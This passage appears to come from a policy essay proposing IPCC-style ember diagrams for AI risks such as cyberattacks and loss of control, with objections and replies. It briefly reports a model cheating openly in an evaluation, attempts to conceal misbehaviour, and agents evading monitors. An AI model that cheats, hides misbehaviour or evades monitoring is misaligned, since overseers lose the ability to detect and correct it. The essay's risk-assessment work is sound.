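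Suppose one expert puts the first probability at 50% and the second at 2%, while another puts them at 5% and 20%. Both arrive at a risk of 1% and might choose the same colour, even though they disagree widely about both probabilities. A test showing that a new model is an excellent strategist would raise the second expert's risk estimate much more than the first's. A panel that recorded only final answers would miss this difference.

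Baum concluded in 2024 that language models fell well short of the abilities needed, though he saw some risk from future models. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox show that at least one of the six abilities has advanced a lot since then. The evidence on goals is harder to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat openly, and OpenAI told it about attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch something worse. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

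The IPCC leaves a bar white until scientists detect harm. This rule works for coral reefs because divers can see bleaching. For loss of control of AI, however, a fall in detected incidents could mean that models are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection, so white would be a misleading colour for "nothing found".

The closest climate comparison to an AI catastrophe is large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. No modern civilisation has experienced either, and both would do enormous damage that is hard to reverse. But physical models of how ice flows and melts, along with evidence of ice loss in the last interglacial, constrain the temperature at which the ice becomes unstable. People still have to judge how bad the consequences would be.

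AI researchers have no past period to study that is comparable to the last interglacial. Chin matches each risk with a historical analogy, which can help people imagine how events might unfold but can't place a transition on a capability scale. Even with evidence from physics and past climates, the IPCC's 2022 panel had only low confidence in its transition to very high risk from singular events and gave no best estimate. An AI panel that gave a precise score for loss of control would be claiming more certainty than the IPCC panel did, with less evidence.

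A panel could still draw bars for smaller, observable steps, such as agents evading their monitors during company tests. It could leave the bar for takeover uncoloured and explain why. Baum similarly recommends watching for changes in the seven characteristics and preparing to govern more aggressively if warning signs appear.

### Objections and replies

Critics of an AI ember could object to using a benchmark score, such as the ECI, as its axis. Warming damages reefs and harvests, but a benchmark score causes no damage itself, and the harm depends on who can use a model, what it costs and how well the targets defend themselves. Temperature also connects the colours to greenhouse gas emissions, which governments can control, whereas no government can set an ECI score. Zommers and colleagues point out that a figure in the Fifth Assessment linked the embers to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions,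 so readers could see how far emissions had to fall to stay below a given level of risk.

Each bar in an AI diagram could have its own axis. The IPCC has used carbon dioxide and sea level as axes where temperature fitted poorly. For cyberattacks, the axis could be the cost of having a model build a working attack on up-to-date software, which was about $1,000 for Firefox. That cost is closer to what limits an attacker than any general score is. But readers could no longer compare all the bars at one level, as delegates did at 1.5 and 2 °C, so AI embers would probably work better as separate diagrams.

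Rapid progress in AI need not make an ember diagram outdated, because an ember shows the risk at each level of capability, not on each date. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, while the IPCC takes years to revise its bars. But when a new model appears, the marker for the present moves and the colours can stay where they are. The colours need revision when the same capability becomes more or less dangerous, for example because attackers gain access to cheaper models or vendors deliver fixes faster. This could happen within a year. The private and group rounds for the 2022 embers took about four to six weeks, so a standing panel could repeat them twice a year if it kept the number of bars small.

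Enough independent experts might be hard to find for an AI diagram. People who know the newest models best tend to work for the companies that sell them, and outsiders often depend on those companies for access. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

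One way around this is to separate the people who supply evidence from those who judge it. Zommers and colleagues describe the consensus development conference, in which outside parties present evidence at an open meeting over several days and a chosen group of experts then works towards a decision. Company staff could present their test results and answer questions without placing any colours. The judges could come from fields such as computer security, insurance and hospital management. They would know less about the models but more about the harm, which is what the colours are supposed to show. They still wouldn't see redacted evidence, so they would have to lower their confidence ratings to reflect that.

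Another objection is that many decisions need probabilities. According to MIT's summary of the 2025 survey of AI experts, most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. A regulator can compare an estimated probability with that limit, but not a colour on an ember diagram.

Besides the colour, a panel could ask for the yearly probability of one precisely defined event, such as an AI-enabled attack that closes hospitals in three countries for a week. Suppose the answer is 2% if the highest score stays near 174 and 15% if it reaches 190, and forecasters see a 60% chance that it reaches 190. The overall probability is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2%, or 9.8%. These numbers are invented too, but the calculation would be legitimate because it starts from probabilities rather than colours. The colour would still be useful for harms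 that no single event represents.

The most serious objection is that colours can suggest more agreement than exists. In the cyber example, the published midpoint for red would be 184, and the bar would not show that one expert had said 178 and another 192. The diagram could mark each expert's midpoint beside the bar, and the panel could publish the experts' reasons with it. This would be easy with three experts and still manageable with 20.

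For loss of control, marks beside a bar wouldn't be enough. If half the panel thought the mechanism impossible and the other half expected disaster at a score of 200, the average could be an orange that nobody had chosen. The panel should then print two bars, one for each view, and say how many experts held each.
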